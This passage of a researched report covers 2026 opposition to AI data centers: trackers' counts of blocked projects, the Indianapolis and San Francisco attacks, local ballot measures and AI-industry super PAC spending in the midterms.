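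*Musk's xAI Sued by NAACP for Illegally Polluting Gas Turbines* reports that Mississippi regulators held one hearing on permits in February, with only a few days' notice, and later approved them. The approval doesn't settle whether the turbines ran illegally before it. In May, the NAACP asked the court to stop the unpermitted pollution while the case continued and said xAI had added more turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026).

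On October 20, the judge in the NAACP's suit against xAI rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on October 30 the court denied xAI's motion to dismiss it. The rulings let the case proceed but don't establish that xAI broke the law.

Fines alone would probably not change the company's plans. At $124,400 a day, a year of violations would cost about $45 million, less than 1% of the price of a data center like the one in Festus. An order to shut down the turbines would matter far more, because the company would have to find other power for its computers or leave some of them idle.

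The dispute has also created some allies across party lines. Justin Pearson, the Memphis Democrat running for Congress, told the Journal that voters in the Republican area around Southaven had the same concerns as many of his own constituents, according to the full text in To Vima.

### How opponents learn from one another

The Journal reported that anti-data center Facebook groups have 360,000 members. The figure came from organizations fighting the AI build-out, which benefit from a high count. It may count people more than once if they belong to several groups, and joining takes only a click. It is a better measure of how many people a message can reach than of how many will attend a council meeting.

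That reach lets a resident who has just learned of a proposal ask people in other towns what to look for in a contract, which lawyer they hired or how they worded a petition. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) concludes that communities have "internalized an opposition playbook". The similar recall campaigns in Missouri, Oklahoma and Texas fit that description, though residents could also have copied the idea from the news.

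Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) put the number at 843 by the second quarter, with groups in every state except Hawaii. Growth had nearly stopped, perhaps because most places with a disputed project already had a group. These counts are easy to confuse with others, such as the 188 groups in 40 states that Fortune gave in May, less than half of Data Center Watch's count for the previous December.

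Statewide and national organizations have joined the local groups and can supply lawyers and experts that a small town would struggle to afford. The Minnesota nonprofit that stopped construction in Pine Island, for example, has brought several data center cases.

Online petitions have also grown. Data Center Watch reports that opponents collected nearly as many signatures in the first quarter of 2026 as in the whole second half of 2025. In the second quarter, one petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000, according to TechSpot. But people can sign an online petition from anywhere, so a council member may pay more attention to 1,400 signatures from local voters, as in Festus.

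Developers are learning too. Law firms such as K&L Gates tell clients how to protect their projects from moratoriums, and the Hill County case gives other developers a model. But Adam Waitkunas, who works in public relations for the industry, says in Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* that many developers are still "ill-prepared" for lawsuits and ballot initiatives.

### Who counts the blocked projects, and how

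Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, includes delays in its totals. Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, counts only cancellations. It counted 25 for 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026).

Data Center Watch's public summary for the first quarter of 2026 does not precisely define "blocked" or "delayed". The company sells the project-level data that would show how it classified each case. For example, the Festus data center has not been canceled, so it would not belong in Heatmap's count. But Data Center Watch could reasonably call it delayed because of the lawsuit, which would add as much as $6 billion to its total.

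Data Center Watch's first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025, drew on local news, government filings, petitions, social media and official statements. Heatmap Pro also reviews regulatory filings and local media, and it surveys public officials. Data Center Watch warned that several forces can combine to delay a project and that readers must assess each case individually.

It is hard to determine why a developer canceled a project. Heatmap counts projects canceled after sustained local opposition, but a developer who faces protests may also have lost its tenant or failed to secure enough power. Companies have little reason to explain which problem was decisive. The count is therefore more reliable as a record of cancellations than as evidence of their causes.

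Better tracking may also account for some of the growth. Heatmap News counted 2 cancellations in 2023 and 6 in 2024, but it began tracking disputed projects only in the spring of 2025, so it could have missed earlier cancellations that drew little attention. Developers were also proposing more data centers each year, so cancellations would have risen even if the share that failed had stayed the same.

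### What later quarters show

A third tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). The table shows all three sets of figures.

| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: canceled | Relae: stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion | 25 projects | — |
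| January–March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion | 20 projects | — |
| April–June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion | — | 8 projects |
| July–September 2026 | — | $130 billion | 16 projects |

In the first quarter of 2026, Heatmap counted about a quarter as many canceled projects as Data Center Watch counted blocked or delayed ones. If the two trackers were following the same projects, about three in four of those on Data Center Watch's list could still be built.

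Data Center Watch's total fell by 40% in the second quarter of 2026, and the value of the projects fell by almost half. The backlash wasn't necessarily fading, though. The total was still more than double the 20 projects that Data Center Watch had identified in the same quarter of 2025, according to S&P Global's report of that earlier count. The first quarter of 2026 may also have been unusual, because state legislators filed hundreds of data center bills in the first weeks of the year.

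Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers had canceled at least $260 billion in projects by the end of September. They canceled about half of that between July and September, more than in all of 2025.

Another estimate for the same quarter is much lower. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, puts the investment halted at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's $130 billion. Heatmap acknowledges that its figures are larger than other estimates but thinks they are still too low, since only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. (Johnson's article puts the value of all projects withdrawn or stalled since 2024 at $271 million, but it almost certainly means billion, because a single large data center costs more than that.)

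The dollar figures are less reliable than the project counts. A developer's first announcement may be ambitious or vague. CRG, for example, said it would spend between $1 billion and $6 billion in Festus. A tracker that used the higher number would record six times as much lost investment as one that used the lower.

Counts for roughly the same winter range from 9 to 75, depending on the definition. By February 2026, the energy research firm Sightline Climate had only nine canceled projects in its database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), although Heatmap had counted 25 in 2025 alone. The Spectator (2026) describes a list of official rejections and restrictions with more than 70 entries for the first four months of 2026. The list leaves out projects that developers withdrew under pressure, which are the cases Heatmap looks for.

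### Whether opposition has slowed construction

These numbers are small compared with the more than 1,500 data centers that Pew Research Center reports are in development. The 48 projects that Data Center Watch listed for 2025 would be about 3% of that total, and Heatmap's 25 cancellations less than 2%. The 75 projects blocked or delayed in early 2026 would be 5%.

The share of planned data centers that face opposition depends on what counts as planned. Heatmap knew of 770 planned data centers in January 2026, of which 99, or 13%, faced opposition. Industrial Info Resources, a market research firm, tracks 3,146 projects that developers plan to start between 2026 and 2030, at a total cost of about $3 trillion, according to its *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan*. Many of those may never go ahead, for reasons unrelated to local opposition.

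Opposition has a larger effect when measured in money. The $260 billion that Heatmap counted as canceled is almost 9% of that $3 trillion. The average project on the Industrial Info Resources list costs just under $1 billion, while the average on Data Center Watch's 2025 list was worth more than $3 billion. Bigger projects probably attract more opposition because they need more land, water and power. But they also get more news coverage, which makes them easier for a tracker to find.

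Residents who organize have a fairly good chance of blocking a data center. In early 2026, Heatmap estimated that developers canceled about 40% of projects that met sustained opposition. By October, the share for that year's disputes was about half. These rates may overstate the effect of organizing, since residents may fight hardest where a project already looks weak.

Data Center Watch's second-quarter report gives a very different impression, because the 45 affected projects were more than half of the large developments it had begun tracking in that period. The share is probably so high because Data Center Watch looks for opposition, so a project that nobody objects to is less likely to reach its list. Most data centers in the country could still be going ahead even if more than half of the listed projects are in trouble.

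Data center construction has kept growing. Capacity under construction in the main North American markets reached a record 7,481 megawatts in the first half of 2026, up 24.8%, according to Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* (2026), which reports figures from the real estate company CBRE. Delays could inflate that number by keeping buildings under construction longer. But finished capacity also grew, by 33.7% in a year, so developers were still completing projects.

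Opposition is only one cause of delay. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports that Sightline expected 30% to 50% of the data centers planned for 2026 to open late or not at all, and that it blamed limited power and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late. If a site has to wait three years for a transformer, a one-year moratorium may not delay it any further.

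Some of the canceled projects have probably moved. In CBRE's markets, only 1.4% of data center space was vacant, and customers had already leased 80.4% of the capacity under construction. A developer who loses a site in a market this tight has a strong reason to look for another. The trackers' totals don't subtract projects that reappear elsewhere, so they overstate the industry's overall loss, even where they correctly count a project that a town blocked.

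Moving a project has become harder, however, now that opposition groups exist in 49 states. Heatmap estimated that by October, about $1 trillion in planned investment faced sustained or meaningful opposition. Construction figures for early 2026 can't show the effect of this opposition because they mostly reflect sites that developers secured before the backlash grew. Projects that residents stopped in 2026 would have opened in later years, so any slowdown should appear then.

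## The attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco

Most opponents of AI and its data centers have relied on petitions, lawsuits and votes. The Journal also reported "isolated acts of violence" and cited two, four days apart in April 2026. "Isolated" fits what police and prosecutors have made public. The two attacks may also have had different motives. The Indianapolis shooter left a note about data centers, while the document police took from the San Francisco suspect was partly about human extinction. As of July, nobody had publicly identified the Indianapolis shooter, and the San Francisco defendant had pleaded not guilty.

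### The shooting in Indianapolis

Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, supported a 13-acre data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historic neighborhood in his district. The Journal wrote, somewhat loosely, that he had "approved" it, but the project went to a vote at the Metropolitan Development Commission. Gibson had asked there for a delay in March, according to Good Morning America (2026). He then spoke in favor of the project less than a week before the shooting, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*.

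Gibson said someone fired 13 rounds at his front door shortly before 1 a.m. on April 6. He and his 8-year-old son were inside and were not hurt. Gibson told Mirror Indy that the bullets hit a few steps from the table where the boy had played with Legos the day before. The note on the doorstep read "NO DATA CENTERS". Two days later Gibson found a similar note with an obscenity, according to the Journal text in To Vima.

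Police responded just after 9 a.m., about eight hours after the shots. Gibson told Indy Politics that he first thought the noise was breaking glass and didn't see the bullet holes until morning. In his written statement, he said that gunfire had woken him and his son. The two accounts are compatible if he learned later that the noise was gunfire.

The same day, police called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", according to the public radio station WFYI (2026). The note and the bullet holes support the claim that it was targeted, but with no suspect named, it was harder to know so early whether it was isolated. The second note suggests that somebody was still trying to intimidate Gibson. City police lead the investigation, with help from the FBI. In July, a Journal article still described the shooter as "unknown", according to Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping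 Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

The notes are the main public evidence of motive. They suggest anger about data centers, but don't show whether the writer lived nearby, objected to this particular building or cared about AI.

Opposition to data centers was already widespread in Marion County, which includes Indianapolis, but it had never turned violent, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). The developer, Metrobloks, called the violence unacceptable. Gibson still supported the project and told Indy Politics that it would move the district "from blight to opportunity".

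The shooting did not change Gibson's position, and other opponents in the city kept to ordinary politics. Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026) reports that organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councilors in April to expect a fight at the next election. Hedrick's *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (2026) reports that in July the council's president, Maggie Lewis, planned to bring residents' concerns about new projects before the council by proposing a moratorium, after the development commission had rejected calls for one.

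### The attack in San Francisco

The most detailed official account of the second attack is a sworn statement by an FBI agent in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). The agent wrote it to show probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds for an arrest, which is a much lower standard than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The agent left out facts not needed for that purpose, and the defense had no chance to respond.

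According to the affidavit, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses owned by Sam Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt, though Altman was at home and a security guard was on duty. At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama allegedly tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters and told security staff that he had come to burn it down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

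The officers also found a three-part document that he had apparently written. Villalobos writes that in the first part, the author stated that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, discussed urging others to commit crimes, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger that AI poses to humanity. The third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

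### The criminal cases

Federal and state prosecutors filed charges on April 13. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The firearm charge does not require a gun, because federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) separately alleges that Moreno-Gama brought a gun from Texas, but the affidavit lists no gun among the items police took from him at OpenAI.

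The state case is more serious, with 11 counts, including two of attempted murder, and a conviction could bring a life sentence. Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" because nobody was injured, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). But attempted murder requires an intent to kill, not an injury. The document is probably the prosecutors' best evidence of intent, if they can prove that Moreno-Gama wrote it and meant it.

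His mental health could therefore matter a great deal. Ward said that the defendant had a history of autism and mental illness and had acted in an acute crisis. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that there was no evidence of mental health issues and that he had "understood what he believed his mission to be", according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.

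Jenkins's statement soon looked too confident. Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation. On July 8, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a program that lets some defendants get treatment instead of going to trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defense was not seeking diversion for the time being. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The diagnosis makes Ward's account more credible than it seemed in April, though it does not prove that illness caused the attack.

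The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, where prosecutors would have to show they had enough evidence for a trial. No court had tested the main allegations before then.

US Attorney Craig Missakian said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Neither of the original federal charges requires proof of such a motive.

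### Why the motives may differ

The Journal's May report blamed the violence on a "wave of anger" over energy prices, jobs and children. That explanation fits Indianapolis better than San Francisco. Someone angry about a data center could well also be angry about electricity bills. But the parts of the San Francisco document that officials have described are about extinction and the people who run AI companies, and don't mention bills, jobs or schools.

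In July, the Journal made the opposite mistake in the passage that Slashdot quotes, which attributes both attacks to people who believe they must stop an AI apocalypse "by any means necessary". The three words of the first Indianapolis note don't suggest a fear of apocalypse, since a person can oppose a data center in a neighborhood without expecting AI to kill anyone.

Mental illness and fear of AI could both have contributed to the San Francisco attack. Psychosis can distort a fear that many healthy people share, and it may lead someone to act on a belief that others only discuss. Medical evidence and the defendant's earlier writings could show whether he feared AI before he became ill.

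### Other threats and a disputed gunshot

Two days after the attack on Altman's home, someone fired a gun from a car nearby. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly, and not for shooting at an occupied home, a more serious offense in California. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) does not name Altman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. The Next Web called the incident "the second attack" and wrote that gunshots "were fired at Altman's home", but the public record doesn't support that description.

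Some threats came before the April attacks. In November 2025, OpenAI told employees to shelter in place after a man threatened to attack staff at its San Francisco offices, The Next Web reports. AI leaders and European policymakers also received packages containing six-fingered gloves, a reference to the trouble early image generators had with hands. Some people took the gloves as a warning, but they may have been a tasteless joke. The article also mentions protesters who burned a data center in Kathmandu, Nepal, but does not show that they were protesting against AI.

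The Journal's word "isolated", whether it means rare or unconnected, describes the April attacks more accurately than The Next Web's conclusion that the backlash had "crossed the threshold from opposition to violence". That conclusion is too broad for a movement with hundreds of local groups. As few as two people could have carried out the attacks, and officials have not publicly linked the attacks to each other or to any organization.

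That judgment covers only the known attacks, however, and doesn't measure how much intimidation there is. The July passage that Slashdot quoted still gave only the two April attacks as examples of violence, which is weak evidence that nothing comparable had happened since. But a threat to a county official might get no national coverage. To find out whether AI has made such threats more common, researchers would need to count them the same way over several years and compare them with threats over other local disputes, such as landfills or housing.

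### Whether warnings of catastrophe encourage violence

In a blog post responding to the attack, Altman accepted that criticism of AI came from "sincere concern" about the stakes and welcomed good-faith debate, according to Local News Matters. He also asked people to tone down their rhetoric and "try to have fewer explosions in fewer homes, figuratively and literally".

Altman made his appeal just after the New Yorker published a critical profile of him (The Next Web, 2026). There is little reason to blame the profile for the attack, because the document allegedly listed executives and investors from several companies, and its stated concern was humanity's survival rather than Altman's character.

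Warnings of extinction are a more plausible influence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on artificial neural networks, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humans at 10% to 20%. Someone who believes a few executives are about to cause billions of deaths might come to see killing them as self-defense. The San Francisco document, as prosecutors describe it, combines that fear with a call for violence.

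But most people who hear these warnings don't become violent. The voters in The Argument's poll who thought extinction likely would amount to tens of millions of people nationwide, so the belief alone is not enough to make someone violent. The poll can't rule out an effect on a very small number of people, perhaps including some who are seriously ill, because it can't detect anything that rare.

Many of the people most worried about extinction have chosen public protest. According to the Journal article, as quoted by Slashdot, a 27-year-old activist led sit-ins at OpenAI, and others have left their careers for think tanks, nonprofits and protest groups. In February 2026, hundreds of people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. These protests give frightened people an alternative to violence, but they also spread the fear to a larger audience.

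Asking people to stop warning about extinction would also have a downside if the danger is real. It is easier to justify asking them not to publish executives' home addresses or describe murder as self-defense. Chris Lehane's complaint about "doomers" does little to explain the attack on Altman, since he was discussing why the public dislikes AI. Even if warnings of extinction influenced the San Francisco suspect, they would not explain why someone shot at Gibson's door over a data center.

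## The midterm elections and the industry's campaign money

On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The same night, Democrats who had promised to restrict data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The ballot measures are much stronger evidence of what voters thought about data centers than the governors' races, because Democrats were gaining seats across the country for many reasons. AI executives and investors had funded super PACs to shape the next Congress, but those groups entered few close races in November and lost most of them.

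### How Justin Pearson's campaign ended

Justin Pearson, the Memphis Democrat whom the Journal named as a candidate running on the issue, won his primary in August but then lost to Brent Taylor, a Republican state senator, according to the Associated Press' *Republican Brent Taylor wins election to U.S. House* (2026). Pearson was already well known because the Tennessee House had expelled him in 2023 over a gun control protest.

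Pearson's defeat is weak evidence of how voters see data centers, because Republican officials had redrawn the district that year. The old district was compact, centered on Memphis and majority Black. The new one runs about 200 miles east across rural areas before turning north toward Nashville, and 71% of its voters were not in the old district (Lieb and Hall, 2026, *Pearson and Taylor to face off for Tennessee congressional seat*). The change turned a solidly Democratic seat into a solidly Republican one (Parks, 2026, *Justin Pearson wins Democratic primary for Tennessee's redrawn 9th District*). Many of the new voters lived far from the xAI data center that Pearson had campaigned against.

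Pearson may even have done well for a Democrat in that district. Royer (2026), in *Brent Taylor won two races. Here’s what may happen now*, reports that Taylor had only 49.63% of the vote in an early count. But Democrats did well in much of the country, and a report about Taylor's personal conduct came out in the last days of the campaign. Either could explain a close result even if data centers had no effect on the vote.

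Many candidates besides Pearson raised the issue. The Washington Post reviewed campaign websites and found that candidates in 40% of races listed AI and data centers as an issue, according to Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism*. That was more than for cryptocurrency, Israel or manufacturing, and slightly less than for guns. The share of candidates who listed it could be well below 40%, since a race may have counted if only one candidate did.

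Democrats raised most AI topics more often than Republicans did. They accounted for 84% of the attention to data centers, 76% to children's safety and 72% to jobs. Republicans led on China and national security, with 76%. (Gizmodo presents these figures as how often each party's candidates raised a topic, but they are almost certainly each party's share of the total, because each pair adds to 100%.) Democrats also accounted for 70% of the attention to AI's broad benefits, so they were not only attacking the technology.

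### The 41 ballot measures

A local ballot measure tests opinion of data centers more directly than a race between candidates who disagree about many things. The election website Ballotpedia sorted the November measures by type in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The table uses broader categories.

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Passed |
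| Partial ban, such as one on large data centers only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Advisory question opposing data centers | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory question supporting data centers | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval for a particular site | 6 | Failed |
| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Failed |

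Only the last of these results favored data centers. Of the 41 measures, 32 were binding and nine were advisory, so officials can legally ignore those nine.

Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Maine had four, Kansas had three, and California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each.

*Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that many of the bans used the same threshold, 25 megawatts of peak demand. That limit rules out any hyperscale data center. The one in Saline Township, Michigan, would need 55 times as much power. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that the Ohio towns of Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury adopted bans of this kind, while Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua banned data centers outright. Ballotpedia counted only three full bans in Ohio, probably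 because it treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial.

Other measures set conditions on future development. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, requires one if a data center on a former industrial site would cost more than $450 million. In Perry, Ohio, a hyperscale developer that wants certain tax breaks must first give the community financial guarantees.

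Voters evidently understood which answer would restrict data centers and weren't just voting no out of confusion, as people sometimes do on ballot questions. Montminy found that a yes vote would have limited data centers in 28 of the measures and allowed or supported them in the other 13. Voters said yes to 27 of the 28 and no to all 13.

Across all the measures, 77% of voters sided against data centers, according to Mahoney (2026), *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton each passed theirs with 70% or more of the vote, the group's co-founder Jessica Baker said in Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Unless one party dominates a town, a measure can't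 get 70% without many votes from both parties.

These towns were not typical, however. In September, 31 of the 38 measures Ballotpedia knew of had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Residents start a petition where they already oppose a project or fear one, and they need enough support to collect the signatures. A town content with its data center is unlikely to hold a vote. The record of 40 out of 41 therefore shows how strong opposition is where people organize, but it would overstate opposition in the country as a whole.

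No state held a statewide vote on data centers. Organizers in Ohio proposed a constitutional amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, but they did not collect the 413,487 signatures they needed by July 1. They now hope to put it to voters in November 2027. A statewide vote would be more informative than dozens of local ones, because it would include cities and towns where nobody has proposed a data center.

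### The exceptions in Harwood and Clarksville

Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, voted 325 to 105 against a measure that would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large project, according to Greenwood (2026) in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*.

That headline is overstated. The measure would have set conditions for future projects but not banned any, and it would not have affected the data center that Applied Digital, a Texas company, already had permission to build there. Harwood's mayor, Blake Hankey, opposed the measure but objected to treating the result as a referendum on data centers. Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026) reports that the residents who proposed the measure blamed their defeat on a campaign against it. Only 430 people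 voted, so even a modest campaign could have reached nearly all of them.

A second exception came on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed the city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction, according to Platt (2026), in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*. The city council had authorized the bonds in July, and residents gathered 425 signatures to force a vote on each of two ordinances. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, notes that the vote was about financing and did not directly decide whether the data center would be built. Under the ordinances, the city leases the project to companies that make agreed payments in place of taxes.

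Voters in both places had a data center already on the way, and neither vote could directly stop it. That may have made voters less hostile, or made the vote seem less important. But voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, restricted future projects in April even though one was already under construction there, so the explanation doesn't hold everywhere.

Before Clarksville voted, Ballotpedia had counted 47 measures in 2026, 46 of which went against data centers. The two Arkansas ordinances bring that to 46 out of 49. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes a week later on a ban on data centers above 25 megawatts.

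### The governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia

Most voters had no data center measure on their ballots, but many could choose between candidates who disagreed about the issue. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships that Republicans had long held in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. All three states have many data centers built or planned.

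In Texas, Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after blaming him for the speed of data center construction. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that Hinojosa called for a moratorium until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the state's Senate race, wanted to end the sales tax exemption for data centers. One research group projects that the exemption will cost Texas about $3.3 billion.

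Abbott had also changed course before the election. On September 21, he told the state's environmental regulator to halt data center permits. Texans who trusted this reversal could therefore have voted for either candidate in November and expected fewer data centers. The order suggests that Abbott thought the issue was losing him votes.

In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms called for a statewide pause in data center construction. *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that Ohio's incoming governor also promised a moratorium. An October poll by Bowling Green State University had found that 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers, so the promise carried little political risk. Maine's incoming governor, Hannah Pingree, had called for a pause too.

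Georgians also elected a third Democrat to the five-member Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, giving the party control for the first time since 1996. Democrats had won their other two seats in special elections in 2025, when the effect of data centers on electricity bills was a prominent issue. The commission has more direct power over what households pay for electricity than any other office that changed hands.

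The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of the country's planned capacity, Stanciuc reports.

### Leading the Future and Public First

While residents were collecting signatures, two networks of super PACs were raising money from the AI industry. The networks disagree about regulation, so treating all their spending as support for one side is misleading.

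Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

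Public First formed months later to counter Leading the Future and wants stronger safeguards. (The research firm Public First, which polls on data centers, is a separate organization.) The network's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

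Each network has one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans, so it can have allies in Congress whichever party wins. The model was Fairshake, a super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on behalf of the cryptocurrency industry. It spent some of the money against candidates who opposed the industry and the rest in support of friendly candidates in both parties. A group like this can influence even lawmakers it never spends money against, because they know it could.

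Public First's position on regulation does not make it an opponent of data centers. Much of the network's money comes from Anthropic, which needs data centers as much as its rivals do. A developer is building a 6,400-megawatt site in Texas meant mostly for the company. A voter who wanted to stop a local project had no obvious ally in either network.

The Journal reported in May that the industry was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to fight the backlash. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle, according to a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White and cited by Stan. Some of that money came from Public First, which advocated more regulation. The Journal's figure may be right if it includes advertising, lobbying, state races and money donors had promised, but spending on candidates for Congress was far lower.

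### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in June for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, State Assembly member Alex Bores, had helped write the RAISE Act, a New York law on AI safety. That made him a natural target for Leading the Future, which opposes separate state rules on AI.

Sledge found from federal election records that the two networks spent a combined $21.3 million for or against Bores, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Stan puts Leading the Future's share at more than $8.1 million and Public First's at about $15 million. Those figures add up to about $23 million, more than Sledge's total, perhaps because the two counts treat allied groups differently.

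Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, even though outside groups spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. Spending totals alone therefore don't explain his loss, even if it looks like a victory for Leading the Future. Lasher had other strengths with voters, and the result can't show how many people changed their minds because of an advertisement about AI.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent may have replaced one supporter of AI regulation with another. The group could still benefit if the campaign made other state legislators nervous about writing AI laws, but those legislators also saw another network spend $15 million to defend a fellow legislator.

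### Few close races in November

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided competitive races. By October 29, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign finance, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public despised the data center boom. On this view, the networks stayed out of close races because voters would hold AI money against the candidates it supported. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

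At least some of the caution has a simpler explanation. Supporting candidates who are sure to win is an inexpensive way to make friends in Congress, and Fairshake did the same in 2024, before the backlash. Still, the AI networks spent aggressively in June and held back in the fall, which suggests that something had made them more careful. It might have been public anger, or having spent so much on Bores for so little.

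Among close general elections, they spent the most on the Senate race in South Carolina. Stan reports that two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. White puts the AI money in that race at nearly $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

### Which money belonged to AI

Many reports on the midterms combined AI money with cryptocurrency money. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reported that the two industries' super PACs lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

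Cryptocurrency groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, or 68%. AI groups spent most of the rest. The table breaks down the money spent in the 12 races, using the amounts White gives for each.

| Race | Cryptocurrency money | AI money | Result for the side they backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | More than $64 million | None listed | Lost |
| South Carolina Senate | None listed | Nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
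| Wisconsin 1st District | $1.9 million | None listed | Lost |
| Texas Senate | $1.4 million | None listed | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $810,000 | Just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | More than $200,000 | $960,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | None listed | $810,000 | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | $700,000 | $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | None listed | $81,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | None listed | $509,000 for one candidate, $612,000 against her | Split |
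| Nebraska Senate | About $13.9 million | $263,000 | Won |
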